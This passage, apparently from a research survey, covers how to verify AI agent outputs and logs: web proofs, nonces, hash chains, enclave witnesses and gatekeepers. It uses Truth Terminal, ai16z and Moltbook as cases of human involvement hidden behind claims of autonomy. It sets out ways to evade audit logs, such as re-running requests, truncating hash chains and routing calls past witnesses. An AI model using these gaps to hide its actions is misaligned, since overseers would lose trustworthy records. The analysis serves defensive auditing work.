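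The company would have to notarise every attempt, since it can't know beforehand which reply it will like. This gives the notary only a little evidence, because in TLSNotary's joint-key mode the notary doesn't learn the server's name and can't easily tell ten attempts at one question from ten ordinary requests. The company could also experiment without a notary until it found a wording that usually produced the answer it wanted.

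### People behind "autonomous" agents

Grigor and colleagues have thin evidence for the impersonated and manipulated agents they cite as a reason for VET. They state the impersonation as fact, but their source is a single post on X from October 2024 about a project called raiba ai, so the impersonation is best treated as an allegation. They cite two more posts on X for the claims that developers manipulated outputs to advertise crypto tokens or authorise salary payments.

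One of those posts concerns Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own X account and a better-documented history. According to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, Andy Ayrey launched the account in June 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin the following month. In October someone created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, Truth Terminal endorsed it, and its market value reached $450 million.

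Ayrey was open about his own part. According to CoinDesk (2024), he said in July that he approved the posts before publication, but that the thinking, replies and memories were the bot's alone. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* adds that he admitted the system was only partly autonomous and often relied on human discretion. The Blockworks writer suspects that Ayrey nudged the bot towards Andreessen, but calls this a guess.

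Arkham's *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024) describes a suspicious trade in a token called RUSSELL. Someone bought $7,500 worth two minutes before Truth Terminal posted about Russell, a dog belonging to the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, and made $20,000 within two hours. The timing suggests that the buyer knew about the post in advance, but it doesn't show that a person wrote it.

If Ayrey's account is accurate, he was selecting outputs, not forging them. A web proof for each post would have been valid, but his followers still wouldn't have known which posts he had rejected.

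Grigor and colleagues list the fund ai16z among agents presented as neutral and objective. The fund briefly held about $96 million, and its description said that an AI version of Marc Andreessen fully managed it. Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reports that a person known as Shaw created and owned the fund, and that people made the trades for this and similar funds. In this case, a demand for proof of the AI's decisions would have been revealing, because the AI had made none.

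More recent evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents seemed to become conscious or start religions. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, concludes that people were overwhelmingly behind these viral stories. Agents built with the OpenClaw software post at regular intervals when left alone, and human prompting disrupts that rhythm. Li could therefore use posting times as evidence without relying on the operators' own logs.

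### Checking that a proof is recent

The standard defence against reused proofs is a nonce, a random value that the checker issues and the new proof must contain. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for checking software in enclaves, requires the checker to issue the nonce itself and never accept two pieces of evidence with the same one. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the replies of commercial models, the client sends a fresh value of at least 128 bits with each request. Without it, the provider could return an old reply with its old proof.

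Someone also has to keep track of which nonces have been used. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) leaves this to a gateway, because checking a proof doesn't involve any record of earlier proofs.

A nonce works only if the checker sends it before the operator makes the proof. The shopper's software could have sent one, but the insurer only became involved weeks later.

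For readers who come later, Grigor and colleagues suggest, as future work, using timestamps or a public source of randomness such as Drand, which regularly publishes new random values. A timestamp shows that a proof existed by a certain time, while a random value inside the proof shows that it was completed after that value was published. The reader has to trust the timestamping service, or trust that nobody could predict or control the random values.

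Web proofs of ordinary pages often include the date, because most web servers put it in a header of their replies. An insurer who insisted on seeing that header would notice that the "current" notice dated from the spring. The date doesn't help against an operator that repeats a request ten times in one afternoon, because all ten proofs are recent.

*FlashProve-Next* also protects the order of a conversation. Each turn has a public value, called an anchor, that includes a hash of the previous anchor. A client that keeps its latest anchor can detect when the provider goes back to an earlier point or splits the conversation in two. In the heater case, the client is the company, so the anchors protect it from the provider but don't help the insurer.

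### Logs with visible gaps

Many designs for agent logs use a hash chain, as Guan's AEX does for replies that arrive in pieces. Removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain, but removing the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that still passes every check.

A hash chain can pass its checks even after it has lost entries. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) demonstrated this with Oathpost, a system that decides whether an agent may carry out each tool call. Oathpost saves its decision in a hash chain before it answers, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw crashed, froze or cut off parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and the chain kept every decision that a client had received. Shaw then let the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk. Crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still passed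 its checks. Shaw found the losses only because the clients kept their own records.

These tests assume an honest operator. Oathpost periodically signs a checkpoint over its recent entries, but up to several hundred entries at a time had no checkpoint yet, and a dishonest administrator could have deleted them. To detect this, someone outside the operator's control would have to hold the chain's latest hash, a setup Shaw did not test. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise concludes that if the operator runs an append-only log, users still have to trust the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, explicitly does not aim for completeness.

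*HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing witnesses at five points that an agent has to pass: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. The witnesses keep their signing keys in enclaves and number the entries on each channel. If entry 1,042 is missing, the reader sees a jump from 1,041 to 1,043. But the numbers cover only traffic that passes through a witness. The heater company could make the second lookup from another computer without leaving a gap in the sequence.

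The BAID system of Lin and colleagues has a similar limit. Its linked proofs stop the operator from dropping a turn from the middle of a conversation, but the operator could still run the whole conversation several times and publish the version it prefers.

Basu's proposed receipts can also reveal when the model's answer ignores a tool call, but an operator that controls the agent's software can delete the receipt too.

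Zhao recommends keeping a second record, written by someone whom the agent and its operators don't control, and checking each record for entries missing from the other. In a constructed example, an agent's signed log lists three outgoing emails, while the mail gateway recorded four. Zhao calls the fourth email "undecidable" because the agent may have sent it outside its logged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

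A model provider charges for every attempt, so its billing records could serve as the second record of calls to the model. In TokenProv, a billing protocol by Du and colleagues, an auditor already matches calls to receipts one by one. Ten requests about one heater would stand out if the insurer could obtain the records and the company had not spread the calls over several accounts.

### Refusing actions that come without a proof

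A system can avoid the problem of missing records by acting only after it receives the required proofs. In Primus Labs' proposed scheme, the verifier can be a program on a blockchain, and the system accepts the agent's output only after all the required proofs pass. If the proof of a required price lookup is missing, the trade does not go through. Primus Labs gives no test results, but Peer's earlier payment system used the same principle, keeping the seller's coins locked until the buyer proved the payment.

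Requiring a proof before an action works because an operator that withholds the proof can't take the action. When someone reads a log afterwards, the action has already happened, so the operator loses nothing by withholding the proof. The reader also doesn't know which proofs ought to exist. An insurer could hold every missing proof against the company, but would then penalise honest failures too. Zhao leaves open whether a missing proof should ever count as a violation.

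A gatekeeper can also stop the operator from acting on something other than the proved reply, if the proof specifies the action. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization*, each proof belongs to one committed plan, and the gateway won't accept it for another. Under Zhao's example policy, a person's approval must specify both the recipient of an email and the hash of its attachment.

Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* applies the idea to social media, pointing out that agents like Truth Terminal can't prove their autonomy while a person posts their replies, even if that person copies them faithfully. In its TEE_HEE experiment, an enclave held the only credentials for the agent's X account and the key to its Ethereum address, so nobody else was supposed to be able to post or pay in its name. Readers had to trust the enclave, and trust X not to hand the account back to a person.

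Every gatekeeper depends on being the only route to the action, which Shaw assumes but does not test. It must also refuse the action when something fails, but Oathpost by default lets a call proceed when no decision arrives and records the gap, so operators have to choose the strict setting themselves. Permission also isn't evidence that the action took place. In Shaw's tests, 287 recorded decisions never reached the client, and another 4,548 arrived after the deadline, when a strict client would already have refused the call.

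No gatekeeper of this kind stops an operator from repeating a request. A trading agent's operator could collect ten valid proofs and submit only the one containing the recommendation the operator wanted. The operator could also prevent a trade by submitting no proof.

The heater company's assistant has no gatekeeper, because its advice goes straight from the company's website to the shopper. VeriTrade, the trading agent by Grigor and colleagues, publishes a trace with each decision, but its design doesn't make the exchange refuse a trade that lacks one. The trades are on a public blockchain, however, so anyone can compare them with the traces and find a trade whose trace is missing. A decision not to trade leaves nothing on the blockchain, so the operator could leave it out unnoticed.
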